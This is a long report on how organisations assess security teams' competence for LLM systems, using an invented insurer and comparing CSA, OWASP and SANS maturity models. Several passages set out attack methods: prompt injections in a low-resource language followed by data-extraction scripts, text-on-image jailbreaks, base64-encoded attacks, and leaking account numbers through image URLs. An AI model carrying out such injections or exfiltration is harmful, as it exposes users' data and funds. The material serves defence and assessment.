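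Kakkad and colleagues' data do not support their further claim that people with a background in security, or an education in privacy, are more concerned about attacks on models. They used Fisher's exact test, which should give the probability of a result at least as unlikely as the observed one if there were no link. Their appendix calculates the probability of the observed result alone, which makes a link look more certain than it is. For privacy education, the appendix also contains an arithmetical error. The printed formula gives about 0.18, not the published 0.001, and the full test gives 0.73. For security education, the full test raises the published 0.035 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference also runs in the opposite direction to the claim, since one in seven people with a security education chose the strongest answer, "extremely relevant", compared with three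 in five of the others. These answers may not even be about concern, because the survey question cited for them asks whether machine learning is essential to modern computing.

Grosse and colleagues' larger survey is better evidence that knowledge affects concern. Practitioners who reported knowing more, particularly about machine-learning security, rated individual attacks as more worrying. This suggests that education is worthwhile, though worrying about an attack doesn't make someone able to stop it.

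### What has changed since these studies

The four studies published between 2020 and 2023 cover the period before LLMs were common in business, so their figures are a poor guide to awareness today. The causes they identified, separate departments and vague responsibilities, are more durable because they do not depend on the type of model. The best recent check is *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, for which Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants worked in security operations centres, the units that watch for attacks and respond to them, at 17 organizations. They were analysts, engineers, red teamers and managers, and all had used LLMs.

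Awareness had clearly grown. The researchers asked about five risks, including false answers, over-reliance and data leakage, and deliberately left out prompt injection, but many participants brought it up anyway. One red teamer had found a misconfigured Copilot that revealed all employees' salaries.

Participants' practice lagged behind their recommendations. In almost every interview, participants recommended retrieval (giving the model relevant documents to base its answers on), but only one person reported using it. Several suggested fine-tuning (training a model further on specialized data), but none had done it, and one manager said that security operations centres lacked the necessary expertise. Almost all thought that hosting the model themselves would easily deal with data leakage, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services at work.

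These results need some care because the study is about using LLMs for security work. Retrieval and fine-tuning mainly improve answers, and retrieval can give an attacker another place to hide instructions. Some participants had good reasons for not acting on general advice. One analyst called training a model in-house "disproportionate" for the task. Others may have lacked the money or the authority. An engineer described the pressure to adopt LLMs as immense, which recalls the participant in Mink and colleagues' study who had "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". Whatever the reason, people who have only recommended a safeguard have not learned how it fails, though in conversation they may sound like people who have run one for a year.

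Self-hosting is a familiar remedy that can give false comfort. It keeps data away from an outside supplier, but the model still reads any email an attacker sends. One red teamer made this point to Thurner and colleagues and asked for incident response plans specific to LLM attacks.

### A new discipline or an extension of application security?

Practitioners disagree about how much of LLM security is a new field. On one view, most failures are familiar problems with permissions and input handling, so a good application-security team needs only some extra training. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) calls prompt injection "conceptually the same as traditional injection attacks". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) takes a more moderate position, treating AI red teaming as a specialized branch of cyber red teaming, which already has mature methods and tools. It recommends that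 cyber red teams add AI expertise and that AI red teams pay more attention to the ordinary software around the model.

Microsoft's experience provides examples for this side. The FFmpeg flaw had nothing to do with AI, and neither did a weakness that let eavesdroppers use token lengths to infer the content of encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that discussions of AI security often overlook old problems such as outdated components and passwords left in source code. They give no count of such failures and don't claim that they made up most of what they found. In Cobalt's tests, roughly three in ten findings were old web flaws, which suggests that such problems are a large minority.

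The opposing view is that a tester has to understand how models behave, which application security does not teach. Microsoft's testers found that one model usually refused written requests for illegal content but often complied when they placed the same kind of request as text on top of an image. Nothing in the surrounding code would have led a reviewer to expect this. Prompt injection is another example, because the fix for SQL injection does not prevent it.

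People disagree partly because they have different ideas of what the job is. Many AI red teams also test for hate speech, bad medical advice and other harmful content. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most employees who do this work have limited skills in languages, law, ethics and history. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China connected with such work, including engineers, product managers, outsourced testers and an expert in crisis management. A company needs psychologists if it is worried about what its chatbot tells distressed teenagers, but can manage without them if it mainly wants to keep customer records private.

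For security in the narrower sense, the extension view is right about limiting damage but mostly wrong about finding attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues, like the NCSC, advise designers to assume the worst of any model that reads untrusted input, and an experienced engineer already knows how to build around such a component. Finding out what an attacker can make the model do, and how often, takes practice with models but not advanced mathematics. Microsoft's testers found that simple handwritten prompts often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's internal workings.

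One of Microsoft's operations needed both kinds of skill. The testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an injection to make the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A conventional tester might have failed at the first step, while someone who knew only about prompts might not have realized that the function names were useful.

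### Which skills transfer

| Existing skill | What transfers | What the team still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Restricting the data and tools that the model can reach | Very little, beyond assuming that a stranger may be steering the model |
| Patching and isolation | Updating the ordinary software around the model and separating it from the network | Very little |
| Threat modelling | Starting from the possible harm and working back to the attacker's routes | To count every email, web page, image and file the model reads as a route |
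| Checking inputs and outputs | Checking what the model produces before other software acts on it | That no filter reliably catches malicious instructions in plain language |
| Code review | Reviewing the code that connects the model to its tools | That reading the code does not reveal how the model will behave |
| Penetration testing | Reconnaissance, and combining several weaknesses into one attack | To vary the wording, language and format of an attack, and to repeat each attempt |
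| Monitoring and incident response | Collecting logs, cutting off access and investigating | To record what the model read, and to spot attacks made up entirely of permitted actions |
| Retesting after a fix | Keeping old attacks and running them again | To compare success rates, include reworded attacks, and repeat the tests when the model changes |

The last row is probably the least intuitive for people from application security, who expect an upgrade to leave a product at least as safe as before. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how a more capable model can be vulnerable to new attacks. A small model may not understand instructions written in base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, so testing it with encoded attacks would waste time. But a larger model may read them easily. Customers also want models that follow users' instructions more closely, which may make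 the models easier to talk out of their safety training. Suppliers have since made their models much more resistant to known attacks, so an upgrade today may well be an improvement overall. But a team that left out encoded attacks because the old model could not read them has to notice that this reason no longer applies.

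## Working out what the team needs to be able to do

Whether a security team is competent depends on what it has to protect. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is India's identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. It defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". A team that protects a writing assistant may need little beyond what it already knows, but the same team could lack the skills to protect an agent that pays out money. A self-assessment should therefore look at the systems first and then at the team.

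An invented insurer will serve as the example from here on. It has 900 staff, six of them in security, and it runs three LLM systems:

- System A is a writing assistant that the insurer buys by subscription. It has no connection to company data.
- System B is a customer chatbot that reads policy documents and account records.
- System C is a claims agent that reads incoming email and approves payments of up to €1,000.

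### Listing the systems

Most security teams already keep a register of assets. The EU cybersecurity agency's *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)* (ENISA, 2022) describes 12 typical security jobs and assigns this task to the risk manager. But registers usually list products, and vendors often add AI features to products the company bought years ago. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists products whose AI features had exposed users' data to theft, including Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's Duo chatbot. A customer's register may record these only as a messaging program, an office suite and a code repository.

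To find such features, the team can go through the administrator settings of each major product and compare purchase records and expense claims with the register. Network logs show which computers contact model providers. The team can also ask each department what it uses to draft, summarize or sort things, because people don't always think of a "summarize" button as AI.

Each entry in the inventory should record:

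- the supplier, the model and the person in the company who owns the system
- everything the system reads, and who can write there
- the data it can reach, and whose permissions it uses
- the actions it can take, and which of them need a person's approval
- where its output appears, and whether links and images in it load
- what the logs contain

ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar list. Its annexes recommend documenting each AI system's data, tools, computing resources and people, and suggest using data flow diagrams. The details to record about data include origin, quality and known biases, which suits a company that trains models. The list omits who can write to each data source, which is the most important fact for prompt injection.

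The inventory should list combinations of tools as well as products. According to Willison, suppliers promptly fixed almost all the flaws on the list, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Suppliers can't do this for tools that the customer has connected itself. The insurer's inventory, for example, notes that System A has a switch that would connect it to staff mailboxes, and that the switch is off. Turning it on would create a different system with different risks.

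Entries also go out of date. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes two examples from 2026. OpenAI has revised ChatGPT Work rapidly since announcing it in July, and Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, its coding agent stops less often to ask permission. A customer's agent could become more independent after it was assessed, without the customer deciding to change it.

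### Three questions about exposure

The team can then rate each system by asking three questions:

1. Does it read content that an outsider could have written?
2. Can it reach private data or sensitive systems?
3. Can it change anything, or send data out?

These questions come from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta". Willison was concerned only with data theft. Meta widened the second property to include sensitive systems and the third to include any change of state, such as deleting a file or making a booking. System C shows why the wider version is better, because an attacker could get a false claim paid without stealing any data.

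Meta's limit of two properties for an unsupervised agent applies within a session, which is a stretch of work that starts with an empty context window (the text the model has in front of it). An agent that needs all three properties can be supervised through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its owner's inbox. The developer could stop the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having a person check each draft that goes to an unfamiliar address. An agent can also change properties partway through a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

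The third question is the easiest to get wrong. A system with no "send" button may still be able to send data out, because its answers can contain web addresses. For example, an injection could make the model add an image to its answer, with an address that points to the attacker's server and ends in the customer's account number. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the number to the attacker. Willison points out that a link can leak the data in the same way if the user clicks it.

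| System | Reads outsiders' content? | Reaches private data or sensitive systems? | Acts or sends data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, writing assistant | Yes, when staff paste it in | No | No |
| B, customer chatbot | Yes, whatever customers type | Yes, account records | Yes, through its answers |
| C, claims agent | Yes, any incoming email | Yes, claims and payments | Yes, it approves payments |

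*The invented insurer's exposure ratings.*

System B gets a "yes" in the last column even though it only answers questions, because the attacker may be the customer in the chat, and would then receive the data in the answer. This would be harmless if the chatbot could reach only the logged-in customer's record, but at the insurer it can look up anyone, and the only safeguard is a line in its instructions. A team that doesn't know the answer to one of the questions should put "yes" until somebody has checked.

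### What the rating leaves out

Meta itself says that the rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes, or less serious results of an injection such as false information in an answer. It also says that a design that follows the rule can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. If the insurer made a clerk approve every payment that System C proposed, the clerk might well be approving them without checking by the two-hundredth claim of the day.

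An agent with two yeses is not necessarily safe either. Meta expects an injection to have "no meaningful impact" on an agent that reads untrusted content and can act but has no access to anything sensitive. That is reasonable for Meta's example, an agent in a test environment. But another agent might read suppliers' emails and update the phone numbers on a public website. It holds no secrets, yet an attacker could make it publish a fraudster's number. If the website counts as a sensitive system, this agent has all three properties. The rating therefore depends on how broadly the team defines "sensitive", and a broad definition is safer.

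The answers also don't show how large a loss could be. System C's €1,000 limit applies to each payment, so an attacker who got 50 emails past the system could take €50,000. The inventory should list the worst plausible loss next to the rating.

Finally, the rating measures what a successful attack could reach, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Models have recently become more resistant to attacks, which reduces the risk of a system with three yeses but doesn't change its rating. Buying a filter shouldn't change a "yes" to a "no" either. Willison is suspicious of filters whose makers claim they catch 95% of attacks, which would count as failure in web security.

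### From exposure to tasks

Once the ratings are done, the team can work out what somebody must be able to do. Eight tasks cover most of the work, and System C needs all eight. The middle column shows how each task applies to that system.

| Task | What it means for System C | Closest job in ENISA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Map data flows | Trace an email from the inbox to a payment, marking each point where an outsider's text enters | Architect |
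| Write a threat model | Describe the likely attackers, such as a gang filing many small false claims, with their routes and gains | Risk manager |
| Limit permissions | Enforce the payment limit in the payment software, where the model cannot change it | Implementer |
| Run adversarial tests | Send emails with hidden instructions, in varied wordings and many times each | Penetration tester |
| Interpret results | Convert a success rate into a likely loss and judge whether it is tolerable | Penetration tester, risk manager |
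| Detect attacks | Spot approvals that the claim file does not support | Incident responder |
| Respond to an incident | Switch off the payment tool, preserve the evidence and find other emails with the same text | Incident responder |
| Assess a supplier | Find out which model the product uses, who can change it and what the customer can see in the logs | Compliance officer, for the legal side only |

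Software can do much of the testing, so running tests and interpreting the results are separate tasks. Suppose that 3 of 200 malicious emails get a payment approved. If each email has an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 78% chance of getting at least one payment, though a manager who hears that 98.5% of attacks failed will probably be reassured. The expected loss is at most €1,500, which is small enough that the insurer might accept it, but someone should first read the three emails that worked. If all three used the same trick, an attacker who discovers it could succeed far more often than 1.5% of the time, and the average over 200 mostly useless emails would be a poor guide to the loss.

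System A requires only some of the eight tasks. An injection there can at worst spoil a draft that an employee is about to read, so adversarial tests would be a poor use of six people's time. The insurer still needs to assess the supplier, keep the mailbox switch off and know what to do if an employee pastes in a customer's medical report. System B requires all eight tasks. The most important is limiting permissions, because a chatbot that can access only one customer's record can leak little.

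### What the published frameworks require

The obvious place to look for a published task list is the NICE framework, a catalogue of security jobs maintained by NIST, the US standards agency. The framework also includes "competency areas", one of which is AI Security. *NICE Framework Competency Areas*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes these as clusters of related knowledge and skill statements. Employers can use them to find gaps or assess a learner.

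The AI Security area has become less useful for this purpose. Version 2.0.0 of the framework, as CISA reproduces it, described the area as the ability to secure AI against cyberattacks and keep it contained. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) replaced this with the ability to understand AI systems and "use them in a secure manner", which could also apply to office workers who use AI carefully. The same release gave the area its first published list of statements, 70 on knowledge and 20 on skill. The list may make a good syllabus, but a competency area contains no tasks, and someone could have all the listed knowledge without ever having tested a chatbot.

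NIST intended the AI area to cover only part of what a team needs. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, published while the area's draft was out for comment, described its contents as a "broad, basic set" and said NIST would add AI tasks to the job descriptions. It also distinguished securing AI systems from using AI for security, and employers should do the same. NIST's *NICE Framework Components Change Log* lists no further change to the AI area in the April 2026 release, but that release added a job in supply chain risk management, which may help with assessing suppliers.

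ENISA published its framework in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and none of the 12 job profiles mentions AI. Most of the eight tasks still clearly fit one of the profiles, but the profiles don't include the knowledge of LLMs that the tasks require. The penetration tester, for example, has to know about operating systems, networks and programming, but not about how a model behaves. ENISA's *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)* page somewhat overstates the fit when it claims that the framework "adapts seamlessly to the AI domain". The page also announces a revision that will introduce proficiency levels, with a public consultation planned for the end of 2026.

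ISO/IEC 42001 takes a different approach. Clause 7.2 requires an organization that wants to conform to the standard to do four things:

- determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance
- ensure that they have it, "on the basis of appropriate education, training or experience"
- where necessary, act to acquire the missing competence, and evaluate whether the action worked
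- keep documents as evidence

The clause applies to everyone working under the organization's control, including contractors. A note to it lists training, mentoring, reassignment, hiring and contracting as possible actions. The standard lets the organization decide which competences it needs and how good people must be, so an undemanding auditor could accept a course certificate from someone who has never attacked an LLM agent. But the organization must also evaluate whether its actions worked, and sending six people on a course and filing their certificates would not meet that requirement.

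### Scoring the team

The eight tasks answer the standard's demand that an organization determine what competence it needs. To record the evidence, the insurer gives each task a score from 0 to 3:

- 0: nobody can do it
- 1: someone has had training in it
- 2: someone has done it in an exercise
- 3: someone has done it on a live system in the past year

This scale is illustrative, not a published standard. Every score above 0 should be supported by a name, a date and a document, because people tend to overrate their own teams. The one-year limit exists because the systems change quickly. Each score reflects the best-qualified person available, so the insurer also notes where a 3 depends on a single engineer who might leave.

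| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map data flows | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Write a threat model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Limit permissions | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Run adversarial tests | not needed | 1 | 0 |
| Interpret results | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Detect attacks | not needed | 2 | 1 |
| Respond to an incident | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Assess a supplier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

*The invented insurer's scores.*

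The same person can earn different scores for different systems. Two of the insurer's analysts took a course on attacking chatbots by typing into the chat window, so System B gets a 1 for adversarial tests. The course did not cover agents that operate tools or instructions hidden in email, so System C gets a 0.

Averaging the scores is a common mistake because it can hide a serious gap. Nobody at the insurer can find out how often a stranger's email gets a payment approved. This is the most important task for System C because the agent cannot do its present job without all three risky properties, and the payment limit does not restrict the number of payments. Yet the 21 scores average 2.1 out of 3, and a board that saw only this figure would conclude that the team had practised nearly everything.

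Averaging fails because skill at one task, such as assessing suppliers, does not make up for being unable to do another, such as testing the team's own agent. The average also gives a writing assistant's scores the same weight as a payment agent's. If the insurer raised System A's two scores of 2 to 3, its overall average would rise to 2.2. The average would rise by the same amount if someone learned to test System C and did so in an exercise, which would be far more valuable. The scores are also only labels for kinds of evidence, so the step from 0 to 1 need not equal the step from 2 to 3.

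It is better to choose the essential tasks for each system before scoring, so that nobody can pick the ones the team is good at, and then to report the lowest score and the task it belongs to. The insurer decides that a system with three yeses needs at least a 2 on every essential task. System B passes on limiting permissions because an engineer has restricted a test copy of the chatbot to one customer's record, but the live chatbot can still look up anyone. The table scores only what people can do, so the state of the insurer's controls and processes needs a separate score, and maturity models exist for this. System C's entry in the report to the board reads "adversarial tests: 0". The insurer can act on that immediately, but it still needs to check the higher scores with exercises because they are so far based on the team's own records.

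## Scoring the security programme with a maturity model

To score the insurer's controls and processes, an assessor checks, for example, whether somebody keeps the inventory current and whether logs are kept long enough for an investigation. Maturity models for AI now offer a scale for this. *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), from Cycode, which sells security tools to software developers, counts five published between August 2025 and June 2026. The models from the Cloud Security Alliance, OWASP and SANS measure different things, so the same insurer could get three different results.

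### How a maturity model works

A maturity model divides a security programme into categories, such as governance and incident response, and describes several levels for each. Most maturity models for AI borrow their levels from the Capability Maturity Model, an older scale from software engineering. At the lowest level, people improvise. Further up, they follow a written process that is the same across the organization, and at the top they measure the process and keep improving it. For each category, an assessor picks the level that best describes what the organization does now. The organization then chooses a target level and lists the work needed to reach it.

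Assessors don't have time to check every control in a large company, so they look for indicators, which are a few facts that an organization at a given level could normally show. For example, a level 2 indicator might be that staff compare three lists by hand, which suggests that the company has stopped improvising but does not yet have a standard process.

An indicator is informative only if companies that meet it usually follow other good practices too. A company that reads the indicators first and does only what they describe can reach a level without the other practices that level is supposed to represent.

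### The Cloud Security Alliance's model

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit association that publishes security guidance, released its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* on 19 May 2026. The model measures a company's whole programme for protecting the AI it uses, not how well its security team uses AI or whether a particular AI project is secure. The Alliance has a separate catalogue of controls for single projects. The model is designed for companies that already run an ordinary security programme, so a company without one should set one up first.

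The twelve categories fall into three domains:

| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance; organization management (enforcing governance decisions by technical means); identity and access; security monitoring |
| Structural | Infrastructure; models; applications; data |
| Procedural | Risk and supplier assessment; AI-supported development and the software supply chain; privacy, compliance and audit; incident response |

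The five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. Level 1 has no indicators because it means having no AI-specific capabilities. Each category has one to three indicators for each of the other four levels, for a total of 48 to 144.

Each indicator is also labelled with the types of deployment it applies to. A company may host a model itself, call one through a cloud provider's managed service, or use one directly from its developer or inside a purchased product. The insurer hosts none of its models itself, so it can skip the indicators that apply only to self-hosting.

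The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that security leaders start with a 30-minute first pass, comparing their programme with the general description of each level. They then set a dated target for each category and assess the programme against the indicators, which takes far more work. A companion document explains why each indicator suggests its level and what an assessor should examine, such as logs, configurations and training records. The Alliance considers an annual reassessment reasonable, with quarterly checks on the worst gaps for larger or riskier programmes.

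The Alliance says most organizations should not aim for level 5 in most categories, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk very little. It suggests levels 3 to 4 in the foundational and structural categories for many enterprises, and levels 2 to 3 for organizations that are small or new to AI. Cycode warns that by the time a model reaches a steering committee, this advice has usually been dropped and the plan is to reach level 5.

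The indicators have had less outside scrutiny than the rest of the model. Mogull, the Alliance's chief analyst, wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) that the structure had drawn more than 600 comments in public review, but that the indicators had not yet had a public review. Mogull called this the next phase, and the Alliance does not appear to have announced a completed review since. Version 2.0 of its earlier cloud security model did have a public peer review, according to Securosis' *Check Out the Shiny New Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0*. Until the Alliance completes a review of the AI indicators, a company should read the reasoning behind an indicator before spending money to satisfy it.

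### OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment

OWASP published its AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) in August 2025. It adapts the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), OWASP's older scale for software security. *AI Inside* (Meucci, 2025), a set of conference slides by the project's leader, lists eight areas: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations.

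Several of these go well beyond security. An assessor asks whether a system treats people fairly, whether users control their information, and whether anyone has tested the system. This breadth is somewhat useful to the insurer, whose claims agent could treat one group of customers worse than another even without an attacker. But a good overall result could come mostly from work on fairness and privacy.

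Each area has three levels and two streams. Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA* calls the streams "Create & Promote", for putting a practice in place, and "Measure & Improve", for monitoring and refining it. A company that requires every chatbot to pass a test, but keeps no record of the results, would score higher in "Create & Promote" than in "Measure & Improve".

SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* describes two ways to carry out the assessment. In the lightweight version, assessors use interviews and documents to answer yes-or-no questions, without much checking. In the detailed version, they also verify the answers, for example by reading project files and interviewing staff to confirm that risk assessments take place and are of the intended quality.

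Sources describe AIMA's scoring differently. According to SecurityCareers.help, an organization reaches a level by answering "yes" to every question for that level and those below it, and earns a plus sign for meeting some of the next level's criteria. Meucci gives four possible answers, worth 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. Suppose a company has partly done everything level 1 requires. It could score 0.66 on each question under the four-answer scale. With yes-or-no questions, a strict assessor would put it at level 0 and a generous one at level 1. Two AIMA scores are therefore comparable only if the assessors used the same method.

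OWASP also has a newer framework for agents that is easy to confuse with AIMA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that OWASP published it on 3 June 2026. According to Cycode, it combines nine tiers of AI adoption with five levels of governance, and marks a few of the 45 combinations as unsafe to deploy. It rates each use of AI separately, so it resembles the insurer's exposure ratings more than a score for the whole programme.

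### The SANS self-assessment

The quickest of the three is SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), an online questionnaire with 15 questions that takes about 10 minutes. It has five questions on each of three pillars, which SANS names Protect (protecting AI systems), Utilize (using AI for security work) and Govern (governance). Each answer scores from 0 to 5, and the result is one of five stages, from "Unaware" to "Optimizing".

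SANS tries to prevent inflated results. Respondents who can describe a practice but cannot point to a document, policy or metric should score it at 2 or lower. They apply this cap themselves, so it works only if they are honest. The overall stage also cannot be more than one stage above either the Govern stage or the lowest pillar.

These limits do not solve a problem with the Utilize pillar, which measures the use of AI for security work. Cochran (2026), in *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook*, gives default weights of 35% for Protect, 35% for Govern and 30% for Utilize. If the insurer scored 2 on all three, its weighted score would be 2. Now suppose it bought excellent software for sorting security alerts and raised its Utilize score to 5:

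0.35 × 2 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.30 × 5 = 2.9

The score has risen by almost a full stage, though the chatbot and the claims agent are no safer. Neither limit would correct this, because both still allow an overall stage of 3. An organization interested in LLM security should report only the Protect and Govern answers.

Some of the top scores also depend on reputation. A 5 on governance structure requires outside recognition and influence over industry standards, and a 5 on staff training requires attracting talent and mentoring others. A company could protect its agents very well without any of this.

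Cochran recommends stage 2 for organizations that make minimal use of AI, and stage 3 or above for most that handle regulated data or offer AI to customers. The insurer does both. The results page offers users a conversation with a SANS adviser who can plan their training, so SANS has an interest in how they score.

### Which one to use

| | Cloud Security Alliance | OWASP AIMA | SANS |
|---|---|---|---|
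| What it measures | The programme for protecting the AI a company uses | Security, fairness, privacy and governance across an AI system's life | Protection and governance of AI, plus the use of AI for security work |
| Who it suits | Security leaders with an established programme | Organizations that build AI or have to answer for its fairness | Small teams and first assessments |
| Size | 12 categories, 5 levels | 8 areas, 3 levels, 2 streams | 15 questions, 5 stages |
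| Time | 30 minutes for the first pass, much longer with evidence | Depends on whether assessors verify the answers | About 10 minutes |
| Evidence | Listed for each indicator | Required in the detailed version | Answers without it should score 2 at most |

The published times for filling in the form assume the answers are already known. The first SANS question, for instance, asks for a current inventory of every AI system, model and agent, with owners and approved uses. A company with no inventory can answer in seconds, but one that thinks its inventory is complete may need weeks to check. AIMA also needs more people. The security company Tripwire notes that no single team can own it, and that many organizations underestimate the time and expertise involved.

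The insurer could start with the ten Protect and Govern questions from SANS, then use the Alliance's indicators for a yearly assessment. AIMA would be worth the extra work if the insurer's lawyers or regulators were also asking how System C treats customers.

### Scoring incident response twice

The invented insurer scores its incident response using the relevant SANS question: after an AI system causes harm, could the organization produce an audit trail from a person's authorization to the agent's action? A score of 2 means the organization applies its general incident process to AI. Scores of 3 and 4 have more specific requirements.

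The head of security answers from memory and gives the insurer a 4. An internal auditor then asks to see the evidence:

| Requirement | What the head of security said | What the auditor found | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: general incident process applied to AI | "We did an exercise" | Notes from an exercise in which the team applied its general plan to System C | Yes |
| 3: AI-specific procedures | "We have a playbook" | An unapproved two-page draft about System B, with nothing on switching off System C's payment tool | No |
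| 3: logs that connect each step and tool call | "Everything is logged" | A log of System C's payments that does not identify the email behind each one | No |
| 3: clear ownership of security and reliability incidents | "Everyone knows who does what" | Security staff and claims staff who each name the other department | No |
| 4: a record of how the agent reached its decision | "It writes a reason in every claim file" | Reasons in the files, all written by the agent itself | Partly |
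| 4: detection and response times for AI incidents | "That's on our dashboard" | A dashboard of ordinary incidents, with no AI category | No |

*The invented insurer's two assessments.*

The score falls from 4 to 2, though nothing about the insurer has changed. The head of security answered honestly. Most of the answers were true of the insurer's ordinary systems, and two described real records that were less useful than they sounded.

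The missing connection between emails and payments is the most serious finding. After a fraudulent payment, the team would not know which email had caused it, so it could not search for other emails with the same text. The agent's written reasons would not reliably identify the email, because an injection can influence them as well as the payment.

Ownership is also hard to assign. Cochran assigns prompt injection and data theft to the security team, and harmful bias, false answers and legal liability to the legal or risk department. But when System C pays a false claim, nobody knows at first whether an attacker caused it or the agent made a mistake. The insurer needs to name one person to take charge until the cause is clear.

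For the missing procedures, the insurer can use CSC's *Artificial Intelligence Insufficient Security Incident Response*, guidance from the Isle of Man's government. It recommends working out in advance how to disable AI features quickly, keeping central logs that nobody can alter without authorization, and rehearsing responses to a prompt injection, a data disclosure and a compromised connector. An August 2026 article published by the Cloud Security Alliance suggests a harder exercise, in which the team discovers that an injection has been working against a live assistant for three weeks. The article asserts that very few security organizations have a documented response to this.

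As with the task scores, the insurer should report the individual finding. If the five Govern answers count equally, a two-point drop on one of them lowers the overall SANS score by just 0.14.

### What should count as evidence

Cycode proposes that, in any maturity model, a named person must be able to produce proof of each claimed level within one business day. If no proof exists, the assessor leaves the score blank. Cycode sells software that generates such proof, but the rule works without it. A blank is easier to act on than a guess because it shows that somebody still has to check.

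Missing documents leave a claim unverified, which is a good reason to withhold a score, but they do not show that the control is missing. SANS Institute (2026) therefore goes too far when it states in its announcement that a 30-person company with a documented stage 2 is more secure than an enterprise that claims stage 3 without documents. The enterprise may have restricted its agents' permissions carefully without writing it down, and the small company's documents may describe a process that nobody follows.

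The best evidence is therefore something that staff produce by doing the work, such as a log entry, a configuration or the record of a closed incident. A policy shows only what the organization intended. The insurer's auditor uses four rules:

- Evidence for one system does not count for another.
- It has to date from the past year, and from after the last major change to the system.
- A policy alone earns no more than a 2.
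- The auditor chooses the examples.

The last rule matters because a team asked for "an example" will bring its best one. The auditor could instead pick ten of last month's payments at random and ask the team to trace each to the email behind it. If one payment in five is untraceable, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one. The exercise might take an afternoon, and it would reveal more than reading the insurer's logging policy.

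### How scores get inflated

Inflated scores often come from an assessment that somebody filled in from memory before a board meeting. Cycode argues that working from memory is especially harmful in AI security, because the first thing to score is how much of its own AI use the organization can see, and a team cannot remember systems it never knew about. In survey figures Cycode cites, 90% of organizations claimed visibility into their AI use, while 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using unapproved AI. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since a company that monitors its network well is more likely to find unapproved tools. Cycode's general point is still sound, because nobody can score an inventory accurately without looking for what it has missed.

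The choice of scope can also raise a score. The Cloud Security Alliance expects different parts of a company to be at different levels, so the insurer would get a better result by assessing System A and leaving out System C. Assessors sometimes have good reason to leave something out. For AIMA, SecurityCareers.help recommends noting when another department handles an activity, which is fairer than answering "no". But someone has to check that the other department does it. In the insurer's case, security and claims would each have passed the question of ownership to the other.

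The Alliance also lets organizations replace an indicator with one that suits them better, as long as it represents the same level of maturity. This flexibility is reasonable, but the people who choose the replacement are often those whose work it will measure. An organization that changes an indicator should record the original, the replacement and the reason, and have someone outside the security team approve the change.

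Pressure grows when customers or executives reward a higher score. In one of his slides about judging an AI contractor, Meucci rates the contractor's own assurances lowest, an internal assessment report as "bad", and an AIMA certificate as "good". An assessment against a public standard is better than a promise, but its value depends on who carried it out, which systems it covered and whether anyone verified the answers. A buyer should ask about all three before accepting the certificate.

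A score that was honest when it was given can later become too high. OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* warns that an earlier SAMM level may no longer describe a company whose code has grown and changed rapidly. A score may also be out of date if a supplier has changed its LLM system since the assessment.

### Whether a higher score means fewer incidents

There is little evidence that a higher score on any of these three models leads to fewer incidents. The models are between seven and sixteen months old, so there has been little time to track incidents at the organizations that use them. Their publishers mainly offer expert judgement. The Alliance points to its subject experts and public comments, and Cochran reports field assessments with practitioners and a review panel that included people from Microsoft and the Alliance. Such reviews can show that a model is clear and covers sensible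 topics, but not whether a company at level 4 suffers fewer successful attacks than one at level 2. Even if higher scores on an older, general security model were shown to lead to fewer incidents, that would not settle the question for prompt injection, where ordinary controls often fail.

The research would be difficult to do well because better programmes detect more of their incidents. Suppose the insurer suffers ten injections this year and detects two. It then improves its logs and permissions, and next year it suffers six and detects five. Recorded incidents have risen even though actual incidents have fallen. Researchers who compared maturity scores with reported incidents could conclude that maturity makes companies less safe.

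Companies that use AI heavily give attackers more targets and have more reason to invest in security. A fair study would have to compare organizations with similar systems, use independent assessors and measure attacks the same way everywhere. To get results sooner, it could send each organization the same test attacks instead of relying on incident reports.

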